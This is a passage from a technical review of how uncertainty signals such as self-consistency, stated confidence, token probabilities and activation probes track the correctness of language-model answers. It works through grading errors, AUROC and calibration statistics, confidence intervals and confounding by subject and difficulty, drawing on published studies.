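where *a* is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Here *a* is practically 1 and *b* is 50/78.5, or 0.64. A true AUROC of 0.90 therefore shows up as about 0.75. For a model that is right on half the items, the same 3% of wrong keys would only lower it to about 0.88. The loss is also proportional to the signal's distance from chance, as *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) shows for datasets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a good signal loses more than a poor one.

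Marking errors are concentrated among the answers marked wrong, so checking those by hand takes little work and is worthwhile. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, inspected every answer marked wrong in a set of 100 open trivia questions. Correcting the marks and removing one disputed question raised one model's accuracy from 86% to 90.9% and the other's from 88% to 91.9%. The models also seemed much better calibrated afterwards, because a right answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

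Whoever checks the answer key shouldn't know the signal, or they may look harder at confident answers that were marked wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a good design for medical questions, in which the auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 keys without seeing any of the tested models' answers. The set consisted of questions that divided the leading models, questions that all twelve models missed, and a random 60 that all twelve got right. Removing the 125 questions with confirmed flags raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

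This design's weakness is that the auditor is also a language model. If it shares a misconception with the model under test, it will reject correct keys and excuse real errors. Agreement among models doesn't prove that a key is wrong either. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a manual check of three flagged GPQA Diamond questions found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

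### Marking errors that share a cause with the signal

Random marking errors weaken every signal's result in the same way, so the better signal still scores higher in a large enough sample. Santilli and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the errors share a cause with the signal. AUROC is too high if confident answers are more likely to be mistakenly marked correct, and too low if they are more likely to be mistakenly marked incorrect. Some signals respond more strongly to the shared cause than others, so their ranking can change, and adding more items won't correct it.

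Their main example is answer length. Some signals use the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every token. Several common marking methods compare the answer's words with a reference answer and penalise extra words. A long correct answer then looks both uncertain and wrong, so the signal is counted as having predicted an error even though the answer was correct.

Santilli and colleagues tested this on open-ended questions, crossing seven marking methods with eight signals, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the signals changed with the marking method. Answer length did well as a signal when marking relied on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the meaning. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks.

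Marking errors undermined one such result. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) first reported that ranking four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. But the marking script had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed on answers inside longer sentences and some models were wordier than others. After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on one dataset and zero on the other.

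Multiple-choice marking doesn't compare wordings, so it avoids this particular length bias. Length can still affect the marks, because long reasoning can hit a token limit or cause errors in the script that extracts the answer letter. Ambiguous items can also affect both the signal and the marks. If two options are defensible, the model may split its samples between them, which lowers the signal, and the key will count many of those answers as wrong. This strengthens the measured relation, but only because the question is bad. A plain mistake in the key of an easy item weakens the relation, because a confident right answer gets marked wrong. Real key errors include both kinds, so the 0.75 in the worked example is a guide to the size of the problem and can't be used as a correction.

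### The statistics and their questions

In the formulas below, *s* is the signal on an item, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of items.

AUROC answers whether the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones:

AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher signal, with each tied pair counted as half.

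The half for ties matters for self-consistency, which takes only a few values.

Spearman correlation answers whether two quantities rise together. It is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks:

ρ = cov(rank of *s*, rank of *y*) / (SD of ranks of *s* × SD of ranks of *y*).

Spearman correlation suits graded outcomes, such as accuracy by subject. With a right-or-wrong outcome and no ties in the signal, it is approximately (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore gives a Spearman correlation of 0.69 for a model that is right on half the items, and 0.27 for one that is right on 96% of them. A strong model's low correlation may be due entirely to its high accuracy.

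A reliability diagram shows whether the signal works as a probability. The experimenter sorts the items into bins by signal and plots each bin's accuracy against its average signal. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from it:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / *n*) × |accuracy in bin − average signal in bin|.

ECE is never quite zero in practice. With 500 items in ten equal bins and an accuracy around 0.8 in each, even a perfectly calibrated signal would have an ECE of about 0.045 from chance alone. ECE also depends on details that studies often don't report. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their choice about rescaling the option probabilities changed ECE by 0.149 on average. For self-consistency, ECE measures the error from treating the vote share as a probability, which it isn't guaranteed to be.

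The Brier score answers how good the signal is as a probability overall, combining calibration and discrimination:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *y*)².

A lower Brier score is better, but a score means little without a baseline. Always giving the model's accuracy *p* as the confidence scores *p*(1 − *p*). For a model that is right on 96% of items, this baseline is 0.038, which sounds excellent but requires no knowledge of any individual answer.

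A risk-coverage curve answers how many errors remain if the model answers only when it is surest. The experimenter sorts the items from highest signal to lowest and computes, for each *k*,

risk(*k*) = wrong answers among the top *k* / *k*.

Coverage is *k*/*n*. The average risk over all values of *k* is called AURC, and lower is better. Meyer and colleagues average over every possible ordering of tied items, because otherwise the result could depend on the order of the items in the file.

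A ten-item example shows how these statistics can disagree. Suppose the model gets seven items right and three wrong. Signal X is 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one. Signal Y is 0.80 on five items, of which the model gets four right, and 0.60 on the other five, of which it gets three right.

| Statistic | Signal X | Signal Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.22 |
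| ECE | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| AURC | 0.06 | 0.24 |

X ranks answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, while Y is perfectly calibrated but ranks them little better than chance. Y has the better Brier score, although it barely improves on the 0.21 that comes from always predicting 0.70. X is the better choice for finding errors, because a cutoff at 0.97 completely separates right answers from wrong ones, and a few marked examples would be enough to find that cutoff.

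### How precise the result is

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends mainly on the smaller group, which for a strong model is the wrong answers.

Take 500 items, of which 20 are wrong, and an AUROC of 0.80. For each wrong answer, compute the share of right answers that have a higher signal. The AUROC is the average of these 20 shares. Like any average of 20 numbers, it has a standard error of about their standard deviation divided by √20. If the signal has a bell-shaped distribution of equal width in each group, the standard deviation is about 0.22. The right answers vary too, in the same way, and adding their contribution gives

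SE = √(0.22²/20 + 0.22²/480) ≈ 0.05.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.70 to 0.90, which is too wide to separate a mediocre signal from a very good one. Adding 4,500 items that the model gets right would leave the standard error at about 0.05. The standard error would be 0.02 with 250 right and 250 wrong answers, and 0.08 with seven wrong answers, as in the best GPQA Diamond score.

Statistics packages use the same approach, usually called DeLong's method, and take the standard deviations from the data. An older shortcut by Hanley and McNeil uses only the AUROC and the two counts. In this example it gives 0.04 or 0.06, depending on which group is called positive, because it assumes the two distributions have different widths.

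The other usual method is the bootstrap. The experimenter draws 500 items at random from her 500, with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two signals, she computes both on each resample and takes the difference, because the difficulty of the items affects both. Meyer and colleagues used this method to compare stated confidence with an average of stated confidence and agreement. For one model, which made nine errors, the 95% interval for the change in AUROC ran from −0.03 to +0.09, and they drew no conclusion about which signal was better. The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty. If a signal happens to rank every wrong answer last, every resample containing a wrong answer gives an AUROC of 1.00 and the interval has no width, even if there were only three wrong answers.

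Whatever the method, resampling should usually be done by item, keeping all of an item's rows together. Ten rewordings of 500 questions give 5,000 rows, but those rows aren't independent. If outcomes on rewordings of the same question correlate at 0.5, the rows carry about as much information as 5,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 909, independent ones. Questions about the same passage should also stay together.

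Some data cluster by both participant and question. Ding's 5,300 rows came from 53 participants and 394 questions, and many questions went to several participants. He resampled participants, then questions within each participant, and in a separate check resampled questions. For GPT-4.1 nano on GPQA, the first method gave an interval of 0.07 to 0.34 for the correlation with majority-correctness, and the second gave 0.10 to 0.30. When two reasonable methods give different intervals, the wider one is safer to report.

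Testing many combinations of signal, model and dataset also makes false positives more likely. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level and no real relation in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 46%. Holm's correction, which Ding applied to his twelve correlations, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. All twelve correlations remained significant. If an experimenter tries eight signals and reports only the best, she has to count all eight in the correction or confirm the best one on new items.

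### Comparing models of different accuracy

A model with a higher AUROC isn't necessarily better at detecting its own mistakes, because AUROC tends to rise with accuracy on the task. Psychologists recognized this problem decades ago. They distinguish type 1 performance, which is how well someone does the task, from type 2 performance, which is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC in this section is a type 2 AUROC.

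Signal detection theory explains why. In its model of a task with two possible answers, the answerer receives internal evidence with random noise. The evidence has a bell-shaped distribution for each answer, and *d′* is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The answerer chooses according to which side of a cutoff the evidence falls on, and is more confident the further it falls from the cutoff. When *d′* is large, errors happen mostly near the cutoff, where confidence is low, so the type 2 AUROC rises with *d′* even when self-knowledge stays the same. For an answerer who uses the evidence perfectly, it is 0.66 at *d′* = 1 (69% accuracy), 0.80 at *d′* = 2 (84%) and 0.90 at *d′* = 3 (93%).

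Meta-*d′* corrects for this. It is the *d′* that a perfect user of the evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d′* gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings reflect all the available evidence and lower when they leave some out. A model with *d′* = 3 and a type 2 AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-*d′* of 2, so its M-ratio is about 0.67. A model with *d′* = 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has an M-ratio of 1, so its confidence ratings reflect more of its available evidence despite the lower AUROC.

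Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks with at least 10,000 trials each. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the correlation between type 2 AUROC and *d′* was 0.9. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC when telling spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek had when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

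The same effect probably exists in multiple-choice tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and the AUROC of option probabilities, across model variants on reading questions with six options. Meta-*d′*, however, assumes exactly two alternatives. Relabelling the answers as "right" and "wrong" doesn't solve this, because Cacioli found that *d′* and meta-*d′* then come from the same table of counts, which keeps the M-ratio near 1 whatever the model does. He withdrew the M-ratios in his earlier version for this reason, but a survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), still cites them as evidence for choosing between models.

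Cacioli's replacement works with any number of options. It measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct),

where H is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome and I is the part of it that confidence removes. In the ten-item example it is 1.00 for signal X and 0.04 for signal Y. Small samples inflate it, so Cacioli shuffles the confidences 2,000 times and subtracts the average value that remains. The division adjusts for how common right answers are, but not for how much evidence the model had, which is what meta-*d′* was invented to do. On Cacioli's data it also ranked the four models in the same order as type 2 AUROC.

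One way to avoid the problem is to turn each option into a separate true-or-false claim. This gives a real two-choice task, but the result describes that task and may not carry over to choosing among four options. Without this conversion, the reliable comparisons are between signals on the same model and the same items. A comparison of AUROC between two models should also report their accuracies, and a higher AUROC for the more accurate model is weak evidence that the signal identifies that model's mistakes better.

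## How strong the relation is in published measurements

Self-consistency predicts correct answers better than chance in every study in this section that measured it, and usually better than the model's stated confidence. How much better depends on the questions, the model and which answer the researchers grade.

### Self-consistency on GPQA and AIME

Ding's participants collected 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They used questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant compared two set-ups on the same questions: nano with mini, mini with GPT-4.1, or mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

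The Spearman correlation between self-consistency and majority-correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of set-up and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The AUROCs in the table below are converted from these correlations using the formula in the previous section. The formula assumes no ties, so the true AUROCs are probably a little lower. Mini appears several times because three groups of participants tested it.

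| Set-up | GPQA self-consistency | GPQA accuracy | GPQA correlation (AUROC) | AIME correlation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 (0.62) | 0.47 (0.82) |
| Mini, compared with nano | 0.83 | 51% | 0.30 (0.67) | 0.59 (0.87) |
| Mini, answering directly | 0.80 | 52% | 0.26 (0.65) | 0.55 (0.83) |
| Mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 (0.72) | 0.58 (0.84) |
| Mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 (0.70) | 0.52 (0.85) |
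| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 (0.62) | 0.31 (0.74) |

A correlation of 0.20 isn't much use for finding errors. GPT-4.1 reached a self-consistency of at least 0.8 on 77% of GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 65% of its other answers. When mini reasoned step by step, the corresponding error rates were 28% and about 62%.

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers on GPQA, but its self-consistency was among the least informative about correctness. The correlation between the two was 0.15 lower for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA questions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.27) and 0.21 lower on AIME. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than mini on both benchmarks, so higher accuracy can't explain its weaker correlation.

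Ding chose this comparison after seeing earlier results, and the participants hadn't recorded which version of each model they used, so he repeated it with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent (0.89 against 0.82) at the same accuracy of 48%. Its correlation was again lower (0.35 against 0.41), but that gap could easily be due to chance. There is good evidence that GPT-4.1 repeats itself more than its accuracy warrants, and weaker evidence that its self-consistency ranks answers worse. A small check on Claude models, described in a later section, found differences in the same direction.

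Ding also compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions, using mini. The correlation with majority-correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). These results don't establish a ranking of the signals, because the intervals were wide (0.05 to 0.57 for self-consistency) and stated confidence was readable on only 39 questions. On AIME, stated confidence was readable on only 3 of 50 questions.

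### Self-consistency on open questions

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, by Zollo, Wang and Zemel, reports stronger results for nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered two sets of maths problems, and six also answered three sets of factual questions without answer options, for 36 model-dataset pairs in total. For each of 1,000 questions per dataset, the researchers sampled one answer to grade and 100 more to compare it with.

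The average AUROC was 0.84 for the share of the 100 samples that agreed with the marked answer, 0.66 for token probability averaged over the response, and 0.64 for stated confidence. The researchers calculated AUROC separately for each pair of model and dataset before averaging, so differences in accuracy between models or datasets can't have produced these figures.

Part of the gap between this 0.84 and Ding's GPQA results probably comes from which answer was graded. Ding graded the majority answer, while Zollo and colleagues graded a single response, which is sometimes one the model rarely gives. Suppose a model always splits its samples 80 to 20 between two answers, and the common answer is right on 80% of items and the rare one on the rest. Grading the majority answers gives a self-consistency of 0.8 on every item and an AUROC of 0.50. Grading one random response per item raises the AUROC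 to 0.72, because the rare answers have a self-consistency of 0.2 and are usually wrong. An experimenter who wants to know which majority answers to distrust should expect results closer to Ding's.

The answer format may also matter. Two random guesses agree a quarter of the time when there are four options, as on GPQA, and one time in a thousand when the answer is a number from 0 to 999, as on AIME. High agreement on a wrong AIME answer therefore requires a systematic mistake, while a mild preference for one option can be enough on GPQA. In all six of Ding's set-ups, the correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the two benchmarks also differ in subject. A better test would give models the same questions with and without options.

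### Calibrating a score with two samples per question

Zollo and colleagues also use agreement to calibrate other signals, and they need only two responses per question. Suppose a model's token probability is about 0.9 on 200 questions. The experimenter draws a second response to each question and finds that it agrees with the first on 140 of them. This 70% agreement rate estimates the average self-consistency of answers that score about 0.9, so she replaces 0.9 with 0.70. She can then make the same replacement for any new answer with that score, without drawing a second response.

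In symbols, let U be the score, S the unknown self-consistency of an answer, and B a variable that is 1 if the second response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Then

E[B | U] = E[S | U].

The method fits an isotonic regression, a step function that never decreases, to cover the whole range of scores. On average over the 36 pairs, this reduced the calibration error (ECE) of token probability from 0.197 to 0.069. AUROC hardly changed (0.655 before, 0.647 after), as expected from a method that only rescales the scores.

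The limit, which the authors state, is that the method calibrates a score to self-consistency and not to correctness. If Z is 1 for a right answer and C is the recalibrated confidence, then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

The left side is the error that matters. More unlabelled questions shrink the term with S and C, but not the last term, the gap between self-consistency and accuracy. If 140 of the 200 pairs agree but only 100 answers are right, the new confidence of 0.70 is 20 points too high, and you couldn't detect this from the unlabelled data. The gap was larger on factual questions, where self-consistency had an ECE of 0.144, than on maths, where its ECE was 0.037. The recalibration also depends on the questions used to fit it. When the researchers fitted it on one maths dataset and used it on the other, token probability's ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.140.

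### Stated confidence

Results for stated confidence vary far more, even on the same dataset. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. After they corrected the grading, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, respectively, while agreement with three more samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790.

The models made nine and eight errors, so the standard error of the 0.956 is about 0.03 by the method in the previous section. The result for agreement also depends heavily on there being only three samples. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three samples supported the wrong answer. Those errors had the highest possible signal and could at best tie with the right answers, so the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.78 even if the signal ranked the other five errors perfectly. More samples might have separated some of the four from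 the right answers, but not any that the model repeats every time.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found that stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers app developers. Stated confidence averaged 98.8% on about 2,900 questions from TriviaQA and a multilingual version of MMLU, and its AUROC was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. For three other small models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. In a separate test of Apple's model on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.75 for consistency across five sampled answers.

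Karmakar and Chatterjee found that five small models' average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. The MMLU-Pro gap shows that stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but not that it ranked the answers poorly.

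The study with the newest models provides the least evidence about benchmarks. In July 2026, Lee had six models match three short handwritten texts to the ages and genders of their writers (*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, 2026). The correlation between stated confidence and correctness ranged from −0.27 for GPT-4o, an older model, to +0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for three models and indistinguishable from zero for two. These figures come from roughly 2,000 responses, all about the same three texts, so a model that is especially sure about one text and always gets it wrong will have a negative correlation, however well its confidence tracks correctness on other questions.

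Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers the most useful evidence on multiple-choice questions. Four large models answered without reasoning on MMLU-Pro and on a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Option probability had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence 0.50 to 0.68. (Kumaran rescaled the option probabilities using a labelled calibration set, so they aren't strictly unsupervised.)

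Kumaran also tested what stated confidence measures, if not correctness. In a separate call, each model saw its earlier answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across all the experiments, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that option probability could explain. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). These results suggest that stated confidence largely measures how willing a model is to stand by its answer. But the same model produces both the confidence and the choice by judging the same displayed answer, so the two may share errors unrelated to willingness.

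The table lists the AUROCs from these studies. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies grade different answers and use different numbers of samples.

| Source | Questions | Stated confidence | Token or option probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues | Maths and factual, open | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.84 (100 samples) |
| Meyer and colleagues | TriviaQA, open | 0.94–0.96 | – | 0.77–0.79 (3 samples) |
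| Pandey and colleagues | TriviaQA, open | 0.53 | – | 0.75 (5 samples) |
| Pandey and colleagues | GSM8K, open | 0.52 | – | 0.79 (5 samples) |
| Kumaran | SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, with options, no reasoning | 0.50–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 | – |

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, warn about choosing between signals by calibration error. They tested small Qwen2.5 models on open-ended factual and maths questions, following a plan fixed in advance. On 842 questions, stated confidence looked better, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070 for ten-sample agreement. But the researchers had calibrated stated confidence with labels, and it scored well by staying near the overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from the overall accuracy.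 Some of that resolution may come from differences between the ten combinations of model and task that the 842 questions mix.

### Signals from activations

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They gave the models right and wrong answers and tried to distinguish them using the models' activations. Simple features that need no labels reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62, while classifiers trained with labels reached 0.80 to 0.97.

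Label-free methods can score above 0.62. Contrast-consistent search did poorly on two small GPT-2 models (0.54 and 0.61) but reached 0.80 on Qwen2-7B and 0.85 on Mistral-7B. Because the answers came from the dataset, all these figures measure how well activations separate true statements from false ones, not how well a signal would find errors among a model's own answers.

Zollo and colleagues trained a regression to predict agreement from activations, using five samples per training question. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.73 when the same procedure was trained on correctness labels. Agreement among 100 sampled answers did much better than both, so most of the information in agreement seems hard to recover from the activations of a single response.

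A successful probe may also rely only on the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether its samples would disagree. On factual questions, the probes passed their threshold in the early layers. But in nine of eleven cases, a classifier that only weighted the words in the prompt did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe passed.

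### Why the results disagree

Saturation explains some of the worst results. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 for a confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, 292 of its 296 readable replies were 100. It answered 60% of the 296 items correctly, leaving about 118 errors. Even if all four lower values had fallen on errors, the AUROC would have been only 0.52. Apple's on-device model has the same problem to a lesser degree.

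The choice of questions also matters. Cho and colleagues come close to testing this directly, because they used one model and one method on several datasets. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets and about 0.5 on TruthfulQA. Datasets that select for misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA, produce unusually many confident errors, and a signal that reflects the model's confidence will rank those errors as highly as correct answers. Something similar may lower the results on SimpleQA. In Kumaran's version, one of the wrong options closely resembled the right answer, and that option accounted for 76% to 84% of the models' errors.

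Differences in accuracy explain less of the variation in how well these signals track correctness than one might expect. In Kumaran's study, GPT-4o was right on 64% of SimpleQA items and 32% of MMLU-Pro items, but its option probability had nearly the same AUROC on both, 0.74 and 0.73. The TriviaQA results differ greatly in accuracy. Meyer and colleagues' models were right more than 90% of the time, while Apple's model gave a confident wrong answer to 68% of its factual questions. But these models also differ in size, training and saturation, and no study here varied model strength alone, so the results can't show whether signals from stronger models track correctness better.

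Differences in prompt wording are another possible explanation. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The pairwise correlations between the three were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, so in small models these formats hardly measure the same thing. Stronger models appear less sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question for Claude Sonnet 5's existing answers, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to between 0.91 and 0.93. A change of that size can't account for the difference between 0.95 and 0.47.

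None of these studies reports benchmark results for a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4.1, which Ding tested, got about half of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong, while GPT-6 Astra gets about seven wrong. The earlier correlations are therefore a poor guide to whether self-consistency would identify those seven errors.

### Reasoning and post-training

Post-training is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text, including training it to follow instructions and to reason. Ding suggests that post-training may explain GPT-4.1's overconsistency, since it can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding didn't test this explanation.

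There is fairly good evidence that post-training raises confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, summarises earlier work as showing that base models, which have had no post-training, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple choice and that instruction tuning worsens their calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows families of open models through successive stages of post-training and reports that the entropy of the first token fell and the margin grew at each stage. In one family, a class of confident errors grew from 1.16% to 2.79%, and the higher figure is nearly ten times the base model's rate.

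*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) isolates the effect of one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. This training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition maths from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and one measure of calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

None of this proves that the signals rank answers worse, since a more confident model will make more confident errors even if its confidence is as informative as before. But higher confidence could plausibly weaken the measured relation by making items harder to tell apart with a small number of samples. Suppose two items have true self-consistencies of 0.90 and 0.99. Ten samples all agree 35% of the time on the first item and 90% of the time on the second, so the experimenter can often tell them apart. If training raises the values to 0.99 and 0.999, the samples all agree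 90% and 99% of the time, so they rarely show which item has the higher self-consistency, even though the order is unchanged. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a change in this direction, with the variance of confidence falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

Some of what looks like an effect of post-training may come from reasoning before the answer. When Kumaran ran Qwen 3 235B without reasoning, its option probability had AUROCs of 0.73 on SimpleQA and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro. When the model reasoned first and Kumaran read the probabilities near the end of the reasoning, the AUROCs fell to 0.56 and 0.54. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence barely changed on SimpleQA and rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on MMLU-Pro. Because the same model produced both sets of results, post-training can't explain the difference.

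*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that the probability of the final answer token was already close to 1 in nearly all the reasoning sampled from the model before reinforcement learning, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Post-training can also strengthen a signal when designed to do so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes confidence from the model's probabilities for the digits of its stated confidence. A fine-tuning method called CalibSFT raised the AUROC of this score from 0.84 to 0.88 on questions like those used in training. Testing whether ordinary post-training weakens the relation would require computing the AUROC of one signal on the same items at each stage of training, with enough samples to separate values close to 1.

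## Choosing a controlled subset of items

A signal can track accuracy across groups of items without identifying which answers are wrong within any group. Most of the results in the previous section come from whole benchmarks, which mix subjects, difficulties and sources. In a controlled subset, the experimenter picks the items so that subject, difficulty or some other factor can't explain the relation between the signal and accuracy.

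### Pooling across subjects

Suppose a model answers 100 sociology items and 100 abstract algebra items, and gets 90 right in sociology and 50 right in algebra. The signal is 0.9 on every sociology item and 0.6 on every algebra item. Within either subject every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.50. Together, the 200 items have 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which form 8,400 pairs:

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Higher signal |
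|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | Algebra | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | Right answer |
| Sociology | Sociology | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| Algebra | Algebra | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | Tie |
| Algebra | Sociology | 50 × 10 = 500 | Wrong answer |

Counting each tie as half gives (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400 = 0.74. That is slightly better than any of Ding's GPQA results, even though the only information in the signal is that the model is better at sociology than at algebra.

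Pooling subjects can also hide a real relation between the signal and correctness. If the model is overconfident about algebra, the signal might be 0.6 on right answers and 0.5 on wrong ones in sociology, but 0.9 and 0.8 in algebra. The AUROC would then be 1.00 within each subject but 0.46 when the subjects are pooled.

The problem gets worse with more subjects because a smaller share of the pairs compares two answers from the same subject. If MMLU's 57 subjects all had the same size and accuracy, that share would be less than 2%.

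The simplest remedy is to compute AUROC separately in each subject. When the subjects are too small for that, the experimenter can count only the pairs that come from the same subject, which gives a stratified AUROC:

stratified AUROC = Σ (R × W × AUROC) / Σ (R × W),

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers in a subject, and the sums run over subjects. In the first example the weights are 900 and 2,500, and the result is 0.50. A subject without errors has no weight at all.

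Logistic regression with a separate term for each subject does a similar job:

log odds of a right answer = a(subject) + b × signal.

The subject terms account for differences in average accuracy between subjects, so *b* reflects only the signal's relationship to accuracy within subjects. In the first example, *b* cannot be estimated because the signal never varies within a subject. Other factors, such as question length, are easy to add to the regression. With dozens of subjects and only a few items in each, ordinary logistic regression exaggerates *b*. Conditional logistic regression, which uses only comparisons within a subject, is safer in that case.

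The pooled figure is correct for someone who will use the model on the same mixture of sociology and algebra, since she should trust the algebra answers less. But she could learn that from the model's accuracy in each subject, and the signal doesn't help someone who only asks about algebra.

### Difficulty as the rival explanation

Difficulty causes the same problem and is harder to control for, because items rarely come with good difficulty labels. Bao and colleagues sorted 200 competition maths problems from E2H-AMC into four difficulty bands and ran GPT-5.4 on them. It got 11 of the 33 hardest right, 24 of the 35 hard ones, 34 of the 37 easy ones and 89 of the 95 easiest. Using the band alone as the signal gives an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-5.4's answers. The same calculation on 200 MMLU questions gives 0.84, although GPT-5.4 made only 16 errors on them. A signal that tracked only difficulty,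 with no information specific to GPT-5.4, could therefore do better than most of the signals in the previous section.

The main experiment tested how closely common signals track difficulty. Bao and colleagues took 500 problems each from E2H-AMC and HARP, another set of competition maths problems, and gave them to eight open models. They measured difficulty as the share of models that failed, always leaving out the model whose signal they were studying. Including a model's own mistakes would make every item it misses look a little harder, which builds in a correlation between difficulty and the model's errors. For example, Qwen3-8B missed one HARP problem that the other seven models solved. That problem's difficulty is 0.125 if Qwen3-8B is included and zero if it is left out.

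The table shows each signal's average correlation with difficulty. Bao and colleagues reverse the signals where necessary, so a positive correlation means more uncertainty on harder items.

| Signal | All items, E2H-AMC | All items, HARP | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
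| Solution length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Solution length tracks difficulty about as well as the two consistency measures, which take far more compute. A model's rating of the problem's difficulty from 1 to 5 tracks it somewhat less well (0.39 and 0.47).

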